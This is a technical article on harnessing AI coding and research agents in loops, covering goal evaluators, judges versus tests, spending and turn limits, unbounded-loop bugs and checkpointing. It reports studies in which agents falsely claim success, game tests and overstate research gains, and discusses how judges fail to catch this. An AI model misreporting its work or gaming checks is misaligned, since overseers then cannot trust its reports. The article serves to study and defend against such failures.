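Claude Code has separate rules for turns that don't lead to a normal verdict. If Claude replies to the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool or making progress, Claude Code warns the user and ends the loop. The goal stays set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next prompt. If a turn fails because of a dropped connection or an overloaded server, Claude Code retries up to three times and then pauses the goal.

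A turn can end while a long test run or a second agent is still running in the background. Claude Code then postpones the evaluation until a turn ends with nothing running. When the background work finishes, its result starts a new turn. A job that hangs would never finish, so after 30 minutes Claude Code sends Claude a list of the running tasks, with instructions to read their output, keep waiting if they are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, then every two hours.

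In an interactive session, Claude Code can start a turn just to deliver a check-in, but it does so at most three times per goal before it waits for the user to send a prompt. On the default schedule, the three would come 30 minutes, an hour and a half, and three and a half hours after the wait began. Before version 2.1.246, these idle check-ins had no cap, so a hung job in a forgotten session could have kept waking the agent every two hours, at the user's expense. Without an interactive session, as in many scripts, check-ins arrive only at the end of a turn.

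### The same command in Codex

In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, published on 30 April 2026, Willison (2026) described OpenAI's `/goal` as the company's own version of the Ralph loop. The command looks the same as Claude Code's, but in Codex the model doing the work decides whether it has finished. According to *Prompting*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex uses the goal text as both the first prompt and the criteria for deciding whether the task is complete.

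As a safeguard, Codex must audit its work before it marks a goal complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the prompts that keep the agent working also instruct it to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear the goal. If the budget runs out, the goal doesn't count as complete, and Codex should summarise its progress and name the next useful step.

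| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares success | A second, smaller model | The working model |
| What the judge can use | The conversation so far | The conversation, plus any file or command available to the agent |
| What happens after turns without a tool call | The loop stops after several in a row | One is enough to prevent the next automatic turn |
| How the agent's attempt can fail | The evaluator returns "impossible" | The working model marks the goal "blocked" |

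Codex may use the "blocked" status only when the same obstacle has stopped progress for at least three goal turns in a row, according to instructions reproduced in an article on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. This should prevent Codex from giving up at the first difficulty, but it also means two more turns on a plainly impossible task. In Claude Code, the evaluator can return "impossible" after any turn that it judges.

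OpenAI gives inconsistent advice on whether to trust Codex to decide that its work is done. *Using Goals in Codex* warns that it isn't enough for the model to believe it is probably done. Another OpenAI guide tells users that Codex stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition" and that they don't need to monitor it. The warning fits the evidence better, since even strong models misjudged their own progress in the telecom experiments.

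Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, combines the two designs. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* credits Codex with the idea, but Hermes Agent uses a lightweight second model to decide whether the agent's last response satisfies the goal. This model has even less information than Claude Code's evaluator.

### How well a second model judges

Judges that read only transcripts have done badly in tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tried five models as judges of customer-service runs. Given one run that succeeded and one in which the agent falsely claimed success, the best combination of model and prompt rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, didn't raise the best result.

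The judges relied too much on the agent's closing message. They were much more likely to believe a run was complete if the agent wrote that a refund "has been processed", whether or not it had been. Hiding this message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's result from 58% to 64%. On AppWorld, where the judges saw lists of actions instead of conversations, they seemed to take a long, complicated list as a sign of success, and the best result was 54%.

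A much simpler program, trained on word statistics from runs with known outcomes, did better than the judges on the customer-service runs. When each method could flag 10% of runs for a person to check, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did worse on a kind of customer service it hadn't trained on. All five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

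A judge that can see the result has a better chance of catching a false claim of success. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on controlling robots in tasks such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. Claude ended 82.1% of its failed runs by claiming success, and GPT-6 Astra ended 70.9% of its failed runs that way. A fresh judge given the same final camera images as the agent caught 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's.

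In a coding loop, the harness can send the judge the changed code and the latest test output for the finished task. It should leave out the agent's summary of what it achieved, because similar closing messages misled the judges of the customer-service runs.

### Letting a test decide

In the code-repair study by Gao and colleagues, the small model made three forced revisions in each of 900 series. Because the revisions were recorded, the researchers could compare judges directly by applying different stopping rules to the same code. Each rule accepts the first revision that meets its requirements, or rejects the whole series if none does.

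The model could see the "visible" tests while it worked, but not the separate set of "challenge" tests. The last column counts a rejected series as three revisions.

| What must accept the revision | Series accepted | Accepted work that was wrong | Correct completions, out of all series | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The working model | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
| The working model and the visible tests | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
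| A larger model | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% | 1.52 |
| The challenge tests | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% | 1.52 |
| A larger model and the challenge tests | 76.9% | 0% | 76.9% | 1.55 |

The working model almost always declared its work done after one revision, and it was wrong 29.5% of the time. Requiring the visible tests to pass as well prevented 248 of its 265 false completions. It also raised the number of correct completions from 633 to 700, because work that failed the tests went back for another revision. This added about half a revision per function. In the 183 series that the rule rejected, the user would at least have known that the repair had failed.

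The larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, was a much better judge than the transcript readers in the customer-service study. It judged the code itself, and the functions were short. But adding its approval as a requirement on top of the challenge tests lowered correct completions from 78.8% to 76.9%. The tests had already caught every wrong answer in this sample, so the extra judge could only change the result by rejecting correct code.

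The percentages are uncertain because all 900 series come from 30 functions. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 15% to 45% for the working model and 0% to 8% with the visible tests. The 0% for the challenge tests is compatible with a true rate as high as 9.5%. The challenge tests also had an advantage, because they come from the same collection as the hidden tests that helped define a correct answer.

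In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave agents 24 old bugs from nine real Python projects and accepted a repair only if it passed a private set of tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the harness accepted nine repairs in 144 runs, and six of them were wrong. All six came from two bugs whose private tests didn't check the behavior that mattered. A test suite applies the same standard every time, so a gap in it lets the same mistake through on every run.

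A model judge can help catch mistakes that the tests don't cover and cases where the agent has gamed the tests. In Claude Code, a Stop hook can run at the end of a turn and either execute a script, such as the project's tests, or send a prompt to a model. The hook applies to every session rather than to one goal. With a script, the decision doesn't depend on what Claude has chosen to show in the conversation.

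### Why two model judges are not two independent checks

If one judge lets through 10% of wrong work, adding a second with the same error rate seems to cut the figure to 1%. That calculation assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the shares of wrong work that each judge accepts. Gao and colleagues give the share that both accept as:

```
both accept = f1 × f2 + D
```

The dependence term *D* is zero if the judges make their mistakes independently, and positive if they tend to accept the same wrong work.

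The code-repair study supplies numbers for an example. The researchers set two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, so that each accepted 70% of all revisions. Of the work it accepted, 5.0% was wrong for the 7B judge and 4.1% for the 14B judge. About 30.5% of all revisions were wrong, so the share of wrong work that each judge accepted was roughly:

```
7B judge:   0.70 × 0.050 / 0.305 = 11.5%
14B judge:  0.70 × 0.041 / 0.305 = 9.4%
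```

If the two judges made mistakes independently, both would accept about 1.1% of wrong work (11.5% × 9.4%). The measured dependence term, *D*, adds 6.0 percentage points, for a total of 7.1%. Out of 1,000 wrong revisions, the 14B judge alone would accept 94, and requiring both judges to agree would still let through 71 instead of the expected 11. The estimate of *D* is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 13.3 points, but *D* probably isn't zero.

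Choosing a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem by itself. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's mistakes were almost uncorrelated with those of the 14B judge, but 24% of the work it accepted was wrong. By the same arithmetic, the two together would let through about 5.5% of wrong revisions, a little less than the two Qwen judges. At that setting, though, DeepSeek also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct revisions, compared with about 4% for the 7B judge. In a loop, each such rejection sends correct work back for another revision, which could spoil it.

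Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

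```
effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2
```

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). On 1,000 sentence pairs, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets, the best single model beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

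Agreement between the models was also weak evidence that they were right. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally good independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. People often disagree about these sentence pairs too, so judges may do better on a question with a clear answer, such as whether a file exists. But Kohli also found two effective votes when the models chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a judge does in an agent loop.

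A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. For example, the first check could be a test run, and the second a model that reads only the changed code and looks for deleted safeguards. The model may then catch a bug that the tests miss because nobody wrote a case for it.

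## Setting limits that hold whatever the model says

Work can fail tests or a model judge's review indefinitely, so a loop that ends only when the work passes may never end. A hard limit on calls, time or money stops the loop even if the work never passes.

### What a missing limit costs

Because the harness resends the whole history with every call, the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, the totals are:

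```
tokens processed after n calls = 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2

 50 calls:   2,000 ×   1,275 =   2.55 million
500 calls:   2,000 × 125,250 = 250.5  million
```

At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the short run costs about $5 and the long one about $500. An agent that makes one call a minute would make 500 calls in a little over eight hours, so a job that usually costs $5 could cost $500 if the agent got stuck overnight.

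Caching lowers the price of repeated text. Anthropic says Claude Code automatically caches whatever stays the same from one call to the next. In the 500-call run, only 1 million tokens are new and 249.5 million are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls from about $500 to about $52. The 50-call run falls to about 70 cents, so the long run still costs 75 times as much as the short one.

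Compaction slows the growth in total tokens processed. Suppose the harness replaces the history with a 20,000-token summary whenever it reaches 200,000 tokens. The 500 calls then process about 52.5 million tokens, plus another million for writing five summaries. From then on, each extra call adds about 113,000 tokens on average, however long the run has lasted.

But compaction also removes a limit, so a developer who uses it needs to set another. Without compaction, an agent with a 200,000-token context window would have stopped at call 100, after about 10 million tokens, because the history no longer fitted. According to CrewAI's *Agents*, the CrewAI framework summarises the history and continues by default, but stops with an error if the developer turns off `respect_context_window`. CrewAI recommends turning it off for legal, medical and financial work, where a summary might lose something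 important.

### What each limit leaves out

A turn cap usually counts model calls, which any harness can do, but calls vary greatly in size. In the example without compaction, the 500th call carries 250 times as many tokens as the second. A single call can also start a command that runs for hours, and the count doesn't increase until the command returns.

The turn count may also restart. In Anthropic's SDK, a program can send new messages while the agent is working. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn cap, Claude Code starts again with that message and a fresh count. With a cap of 20, five such messages could allow another 100 calls. Spending adds up across messages, so a money budget is the safer limit for this kind of session, although the `/clear` command resets the running total.

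A time limit can stop a hung command that a turn cap would miss, but only if something outside the command checks the time while it runs. A harness that checks only between model calls won't detect the overrun until the command finishes. Developers using OpenAI's SDK for Python can avoid this by setting a timeout on an individual tool. Time is a poor measure of cost, though, because an agent with ten helpers can spend ten times as fast as one working alone. A slow test suite can also use up most of the time allowed on a job that is going well.

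A money budget limits what most people care about, but the harness can calculate the cost of a response only after it arrives. Anthropic warns that spending can pass the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever subagents (helpers the main agent starts) spend before they stop. If an agent has spent $4.99 of a $5 budget and its next response costs 50 cents, the total will be $5.49. The SDK also calculates cost from tokens alone, so the budget doesn't count what the agent spends on a paid search service or a rented server.

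A recursion limit applies to agents that developers build as graphs. In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, each node is a function, such as one that calls the model or runs its tools, and the edges determine which node runs next. The limit caps the number of super-steps. All the nodes that are due to run do so in the same super-step, so ten agents working in parallel add only one to the count.

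A retry cap limits how often a failed operation may repeat. CrewAI allows two retries by default. Caps at different levels multiply. If a tool tries a request up to three times, the agent tries the step up to three times, and an outer loop tries the task up to three times, one wrong address can cause 27 requests. A retry cap also misses failures that the software doesn't treat as errors. If the model returns a badly formatted plan and the harness asks for another, the error count may stay at zero.

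Because no single limit covers everything, an unattended loop should have at least a time limit and a money budget. Past runs are the best guide to setting limits. A developer can check how many calls successful runs needed and set the cap somewhat above the highest count, since extra steps solved few additional tasks in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

### Defaults in the main frameworks

Several frameworks have very different documented defaults. The OpenAI figure comes from *Running agents*, which covers the JavaScript version of the company's SDK. The last row comes from *Budget*, which describes Docker's own software for running agents.

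| Framework | What it counts | Default maximum | What happens at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps | 10,007 | It raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 | It raises an error |
| CrewAI | Iterations | 20 | The agent must give its best answer |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns; dollars | None | It returns a result with an error label |
| Docker | Dollars; tokens; working time | None | It stops the run and names the limit |

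LangGraph's default limit of 10,007 super-steps offers little protection against a large bill. An ordinary agent alternates between a super-step that calls the model and one that runs tools, so the limit allows about 5,000 model calls. At 113,000 tokens per call, as in the compaction example, those calls would use about 565 million tokens and cost about $1,130 at $2 per million. Developers should set a much lower limit for any agent that normally makes a few dozen calls.

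Developers should also be careful about copying the advice in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, which illustrates the error with a graph that loops endlessly between two nodes. It advises developers to look for such a cycle or, if the graph is merely complex, to raise the limit. Its example sets the limit to 1,000, which is now about a tenth of the default.

OpenAI's default of ten turns, by contrast, can easily be too low for a coding agent, and a developer who keeps getting the error may be tempted to remove the limit instead of raising it. According to OpenAI's release notes, setting `max_turns=None` removes the limit in Python. OpenAI added an equivalent setting for JavaScript.

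Reaching the maximum can also lose work. In the forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reports that LangGraph's error prevents the program from receiving the partial answer. An OpenAI user describes the same problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*. The agent had apparently completed some of the work, but the user couldn't retrieve even the last tool result, and retrying only produced the error again.

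Both frameworks have remedies. LangChain's older guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, shows how a graph can track its remaining steps and return its current state before they run out. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's framework, errors can include the state of the run. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that in the Python version, a developer can supply a handler that returns a prepared message, such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit", instead of raising an error.

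When a run goes out of budget, returning a prepared message or making the model give its best answer is convenient for a person in a chat. It is risky in an unattended loop, because the next program may treat the output as finished work unless the harness also records that the budget ran out.

### A limit that does not cover the loop

A program can have a limit and still contain a loop that the limit doesn't reach. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found an example in Bisheng, an open-source project that connects language models to other software. The function handles requests to models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. In simplified form:

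```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
    for tool_call in result.tool_calls:
        if tool_call.name == "$web_search":
            add the model's message to messages
            add the tool's message to messages
        else:
            break                 # leaves only the inner loop
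return result
```

When the model's reply contains a web search call, the function adds two messages to the history and calls the model again. If the replies keep containing search calls, the history keeps growing and each call to the model costs more than the last. The loop ends normally only when a reply contains no tool call.

If the model calls a different tool, the `break` exits only the `for` loop. The finish reason is still `"tool_calls"`, so the `while` loop calls the model again. The function has added nothing to the history, so the model receives the same input and may well produce the same tool call.

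The outer function has a wrapper with "limit_check" in its name, but it surrounds the whole request, including the repeated calls, and so doesn't limit them individually. A cap on the agent's steps would also miss these calls, because the rest of the program treats the function as a single model call. To stop this loop, a cap has to count passes through the `while` loop itself.

A limit on an inner loop can also fail to cover an outer one. If an agent may take at most ten turns, but an evaluator can send it back any number of times, the total number of turns has no maximum. CrewAI's planning option also needs its own cap. Planning is off by default, but if a developer turns it on without setting a maximum number of attempts, the agent "will try until ready". The default limit of 20 iterations applies to the task that follows planning.

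#### How common the problem is

Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, to look for such loops without running the code. It maps how control can pass between functions, models, tools and agents, including routes that a framework creates implicitly. It then looks for cycles that can repeat a costly action or keep enlarging the history, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. GPT-5.5 discards candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

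The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects on GitHub, built with eight frameworks. The first stage produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 reduced to 74. The reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. In the other six, a limit did exist, but the scanning program had failed to connect it to the loop, for example because it was a counter outside the loop's body.

Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. The planner in a project called LiteRAG ignores parsing errors and keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets a reply it can parse, so a model that never produces the right format will receive the same request forever. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no maximum. If a function like this runs as one node in LangGraph, the recursion limit can't stop it, because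 every retry happens within the same super-step.

Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, as in Bisheng, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. LangGraph and Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, accounted for 45 of the 68. This doesn't show that they are more dangerous than the others, since the researchers don't report how many of the scanned projects used each framework.

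The affected projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked alerts from two simpler methods, they found seven more cases that IAL-Scan had missed, and they checked only the 264 projects where it had already found a candidate. GPT-5.5's selections also varied between runs, with two repeat runs keeping 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases.

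Developers might ask a coding agent to check their code. Given three minutes for each of the 264 projects, Codex found 50 of the 68 cases but raised 140 alerts in all. It timed out or failed on 75 projects, so it might do better with more time.

#### What a scan of the code cannot detect

IAL-Scan finds loops that could keep running, but the researchers didn't measure whether any had done so or what they had cost. A model may produce a valid plan on the first attempt a thousand times in a row, and a missing retry cap will do no harm until an attempt fails.

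The scan also can't detect whether an agent is making progress. A loop capped at 500 calls counts as covered even if the agent uses all 500 to repeat the same search. Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded such failures because they depend on what the model writes during the run. They also acknowledge difficulties with custom schedulers, stopping rules that depend on outside systems, and checks on the meaning of text.

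### Loops that outsiders provoke

An unlimited loop is also a security weakness, because an outsider can exploit it without access to the code or the server. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send ordinary input, such as a prompt, a document, a web address or a bug report. If that input makes a tool fail or leads the model to write something the harness rejects, it can set off retries that the owner pays for. A customer who uploads a damaged file can cause the same problem by accident.

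According to the researchers, 65 of the 68 confirmed cases could run up charges and keep the model too busy to serve other users. Five could also use up an outside service's request limit. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, calls this category "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language-model applications.

A public service needs limits on how much each user can spend and how many runs each user can have open at once, as well as a limit on each run, because an attacker can start many runs. With only a cap of $1 per run, 5,000 requests can still cost $5,000.

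A cap on the whole account is the last defence. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes monthly spending limits for organisations and projects. Once spending reaches the limit, the affected requests fail with error 429. The harness needs to distinguish this from the rate-limit error, because 429 is also the standard web response to sending requests too quickly. Many programs handle that by waiting and trying again, so a harness that treats both errors the same way could keep retrying until the next month. Important services should also have a separate project and limit, because one runaway agent can use up the allowance for everything else in its project.

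### Detecting a lack of progress

A hard limit has to be generous enough for the longest legitimate job, so a stuck agent can waste a lot before reaching it. No-progress detection tries to end the loop sooner, when recent iterations have changed nothing useful. The harness can look for several signs, but each can interrupt real work and miss an agent that is stuck:

| Sign | Real work it may interrupt | Stuck agent it may miss |
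|---|---|---|
| The same tool call several times in a row | Checking every minute whether a build has finished | Two calls that alternate, or one search in new words each time |
| Nearly identical replies | Processing many similar records | The same failed plan in different words |
| Smaller and smaller edits | A final correction of one character | Large rewrites that all fail the same test |
| No increase in the number of passing tests | Reading a large code base before changing it | Code that passes more tests by recognising their inputs |

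Jha and colleagues found that successful runs can contain more repetition than failed ones, so a stricter rule combines several signs. The harness can record each tool call's arguments and result, along with the current version of the files and the list of failing tests. If the agent makes the same call five times and the result, files and failing tests stay the same, it has probably stopped making progress. An agent waiting for a build would still trigger this rule, so it should wait using a separate command with its own time limit.

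The harness might first send the agent a message that its last five calls were identical and that it should try a different approach, then end the loop as stalled if nothing changes. This adds only a few calls and gives a slow but working agent a chance to continue.

Before relying on such a rule, a developer can apply it to the logs of past runs and count how many successful runs it would have cut short. This takes much less compute than rerunning the agent to test each rule.

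### Semantic early stopping

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, used this method to test a rule that stops when a text no longer changes in meaning. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. After each round, a small local model turns the draft into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The distance between two successive drafts is:

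```
distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

stop when the last two distances are both below 0.06
```

The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The rule requires two small changes in a row because one could happen by chance, so it can't stop the loop before the third draft.

In one example, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera of plants. The distances after the second, third and fourth drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the rule stopped the loop at the fourth draft. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

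Shrivastava set the threshold on 20 questions, then generated six drafts for each of 60 separate test questions and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the drafts, criticised them and scored their quality from 0 to 1.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
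|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | | (0.670) |
| Meaning has settled | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All signals, with a quality score each round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Highest-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The semantic rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But always stopping after three rounds saved 53%, and stopping after one saved 86% and produced the highest average score of any practical rule. On these questions, a lower cap would have been simpler than detecting convergence and used fewer tokens. The semantic rule would have a stronger case on tasks that need very different numbers of rounds, where no single cap fits. Shrivastava acknowledges that HotpotQA's short answers give revision little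 chance to help, and suggests testing longer writing next.

Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because the loop still ran all six rounds. Scoring each draft was worse. The combined rule stopped earlier than the semantic rule alone, but scoring raised total token use to 2.3 times that of running all six rounds. Anyone who adds a model to detect wasted iterations should include that model's token use in the comparison.

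The semantic rule also doesn't distinguish a finished answer from a wrong one that the model keeps repeating. It would work poorly for code, because changing a single number can fix or break a program while leaving the text almost the same. Even in this experiment, the distances shrank at every step in only about 5% of the series. Shrivastava had earlier claimed a proof that the drafts must converge, but withdrew it. The remaining proof shows only that the loop ends, and it depends entirely on the six-round maximum.

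The last row of the table suggests that the best draft was often not the final one. The gain of 0.115 is probably too high, because the same noisy scores were used both to pick the best draft and to measure its quality. Even if all six drafts were equally good, the highest of six noisy scores would usually be above average. Still, a harness that keeps only the latest draft cannot return to a better earlier one.

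## Keeping the last good version

A harness that saves earlier versions can let an agent go on working without risking what it has already achieved. The agent changes a copy, the harness tests the copy, and a change that fails costs only the time spent on it. In outline:

```
best = the starting version if it passes the checks, otherwise none
repeat until a hard limit or a person ends the loop:
    candidate = the agent's changes, made on a separate copy
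    run the checks on the candidate
    if it passes them all and scores higher than best:
        save it as a checkpoint and make it the new best
    otherwise:
        discard it
deliver best
```

If no attempt passes, `best` stays empty, and the harness should report that it has no verified version instead of delivering the latest attempt. If a task can only pass or fail, there are no scores to compare, so the loop should normally end at the first pass.

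A checkpoint is useful only if the harness can restore it exactly. The version-control program git restores the files it tracks, but not the contents of a database or the software installed on the machine. Tests can also leave behind files that affect the next run. Gao and colleagues found such files in their experiments on real software projects, so they reset and cleaned the project before testing each candidate.

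### Autoresearch

The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI at Tesla. A coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The blogger nasuy describes the three main files in *The human might be asleep*. The agent may edit only `train.py`, which defines and trains the model in about 630 lines. It must not touch `prepare.py`, which handles the data and measures the result. A person writes the instructions in `program.md`.

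For each experiment, the agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and reads the score. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent commits the change to git. If not, it resets the code to the previous version. When an experiment crashes, the agent fixes an easy bug or gives up on the idea. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

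Verdent's guide notes that `program.md` includes "NEVER STOP". According to the file, the human may be asleep and expects the agent to "continue working indefinitely until you are manually stopped". In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports an analyst's remark that the instructions include a stopping criterion, but the five-minute limit applies to each experiment, not to the loop.

Garry's List reproduces Karpathy's chart of one run with 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. The first label on the kept versions is the unmodified baseline, so the 15 may include it. Most of the other labels describe small adjustments, such as a longer cool-down at the end of training. The final code contains no changes from the remaining 68 experiments.

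Karpathy also published the full log of a longer run, in which the agent kept 23 of 126 changes in about ten and a half hours. The score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, and more than 40% of that improvement came from halving the amount of text in each training step. The worst change made the model's input and output layers share their weights, which raised the score by 2.24, more than tripling it. The loop discarded that change, so the mistake wasted five minutes. If the loop had always continued from the latest version, every later experiment would have started from the broken model.

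However, the rule for keeping changes is only a written instruction, and the agent runs the git commands itself. The code also enforces the five-minute limit, according to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*. If a loop has to run unattended, code should enforce the other rules too, and the harness should score, save and restore versions.

### How luck gets into the saved version

Training involves random choices, so the same code gets a slightly different score each time. Karpathy's log includes a doubtful gain from "seed 137", a change to the number that sets those choices. One measurement per change therefore can't establish what Garry's List says about the chart, that "Every green dot helped" and that the agent was right to discard every grey one.

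Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and each score varies randomly around the same true value. The best score will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than that value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives figures of 1.03 for 4 changes and 1.77 for 16.

The loop would also keep several of these useless changes. It keeps a change when the score beats the baseline and every change before it. Since all the scores are equally likely to be the best, the first change succeeds with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and so on:

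```
expected number kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... + 1/101 = 4.2
```

On average, 100 useless changes would therefore produce about four apparent improvements. For 83 experiments the expected number is 4.0, and Karpathy's agent kept 15 changes. Luck alone is unlikely to explain all 15, but the count doesn't show which of them helped.

When a change scores well by luck, later improvements are harder to keep. If the recorded score of the best version is 2.5 standard deviations too good, a new change with a real benefit of one standard deviation has only a 7% chance of beating it. Measuring the saved version again would correct the recorded score.

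Agents also often claim improvements that never happened. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared research agents' claims in 119 runs with the results in their logs and found that only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

### Measuring again

*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that run experiments, proposes a rule for deciding when a gain needs a second measurement. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across runs of the same code. The system accepts a gain of more than 2σ immediately. It reruns a smaller gain with a different random seed and accepts the change only if the second result also beats the current best. Once the system has at least three pairs of such results, it estimates σ from the differences within them, so it runs no experiments just for calibration.

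The rule reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a change has no effect and the score of the current best is accurate. A loop that measures once will accept the change half the time. Under the *AutoScientists* rule, 2.3% of such changes exceed 2σ, 47.7% go to a rerun, and half of those pass, so the loop accepts 26% in total. Each further rerun would roughly halve the small false gains that remain.

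Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the test is too small. With 16 questions, each answer is worth 6.25 percentage points, so a change that happens to suit one question looks like a large gain every time the test runs. Detecting this requires a held-out check, which scores the result on examples the loop has never used to choose changes.

Hu and Tang ran loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions or solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. When the loop used 16 examples to choose, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 examples the difference was 1 to 5 points.

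The overstatement matters most when the starting version is already good. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that an earlier run had improved. TREC is a set of general questions to sort by type, and Banking77 is a set of requests from bank customers. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over four runs:

| Task | Examples used to choose | Gain the loop reported | Gain on held-out examples |
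|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 examples, the logs showed steady progress while the real results stayed the same or got worse. Four more runs of each kind confirmed that the logs overstated progress far less with the larger set.

Stricter rules for accepting a change helped less than one might expect. Hu and Tang tried choosing a version on half of the 16 examples and confirming it on the other half, but the finished loops did slightly worse than those that accepted any apparent gain. Requiring a standard significance test lost most of the possible improvement on TREC, because the test rejected real gains along with false ones. Accepting any apparent gain may also have some built-in protection, since once a lucky version is in place, the next one has to beat its inflated score.

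They recommend scoring the first and current versions on examples set aside for that purpose. With 64 such examples, this took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop needed to score its candidates on 16 examples. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred examples.

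The harness has to keep the held-out examples away from the agent. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn describes an autonomous research program whose written safeguards protected very little, because the program could break each of them without stopping the run. Meiklejohn thinks reserved data should be inaccessible until a recorded step releases it.

Some loops may need less protection. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) argues that research agents can reuse a test with less harm than worst-case theory predicts, because their successful strategies seem to be simple. Autoresearch provides some support. In a two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which the loop had not used to choose them. Together they made it train 11% faster, though some of them may have been useless.

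### What the score leaves out

A loop that keeps a change only when the score improves protects only what the score measures. The five-minute training limit in autoresearch makes experiments comparable, but it favours changes that help within five minutes on one particular machine. In a version adapted for Apple computers, a model with four layers beat one with eight because the smaller model could complete more training steps in the time. With several hours of training, the larger model might do better.

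To limit complexity, Karpathy's instructions also tell the agent to reject a tiny improvement that requires ugly code, and to always accept a deletion that leaves the score unchanged. No program measures ugliness, so the agent has to judge it.

Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, used the same kind of loop to speed up Liquid, a template engine that had been in production for 20 years. Each change had to pass 974 unit tests and a check against Liquid's specification before the harness measured its speed. After about 120 experiments and 93 commits, the code ran in 53% less time. When nasuy wrote about the work on 19 March 2026, Shopify had not merged it, and people commenting on it had mentioned test failures.

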